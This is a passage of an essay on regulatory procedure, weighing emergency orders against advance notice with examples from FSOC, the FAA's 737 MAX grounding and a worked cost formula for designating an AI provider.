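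Fixed deadlines may help officials act, because an agency that must decide by 10 May can't put the decision off until after an election. A stronger argument against procedure is that it makes officials timid, since every deadline gives a company's lawyers something to fight over. FSOC has designated no nonbank firm since its long dispute with MetLife began. But officials can also hesitate when they are free to act at once. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, the FAA could ground the aircraft immediately, under a different power from the one it uses against pilots. It waited until 13 March, two days after China, and was the last of the main aviation regulators to act.

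But haste has produced the mistakes described throughout this history, from Baird's unread letter to the Pentagon's belief that Anthropic could switch off Claude remotely. It also makes abuse easier, since an official who wants to punish a company needs only to call the matter urgent. A short order does limited damage, as is usually argued, only if it ends on time and the customers come back. If Marlow 5 earns $2 billion a year, three weeks off the market costs about $115 million, a large but not catastrophic loss. But WuXi's customers had begun moving to competitors, and two drilling companies went bankrupt after the Gulf moratorium.

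Much of the conflict disappears once review comes after an emergency order and the order stays in force while the judge reads. The public is then no less safe during those five days, though the judge may of course lift an order that was right. What remains is the choice between acting at once and giving six weeks' notice. Let *q* be the yearly chance of an attack that designation would prevent, and *D* the damage. Waiting costs the public

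*q* × *D* × 42/365

and it is worth doing as long as this is less than the value of the mistakes that notice prevents. Suppose notice cuts the risk of a false designation by 4 percentage points and a false designation costs $500 million, so that notice is worth $20 million. With *D* at $10 billion, the agency should wait if *q* is below about 1.7 per cent a year and act first if it is higher.

If *D* is $1 trillion, the threshold falls below 0.02 per cent, and almost any fear would justify skipping the notice. People who expect catastrophe will agree with that result, and they may be right. But the agency chooses both numbers, and nobody can measure either well. If the judge must accept the agency's figures, a provider will do about as well as the first 24 petitioners did against the FAA.
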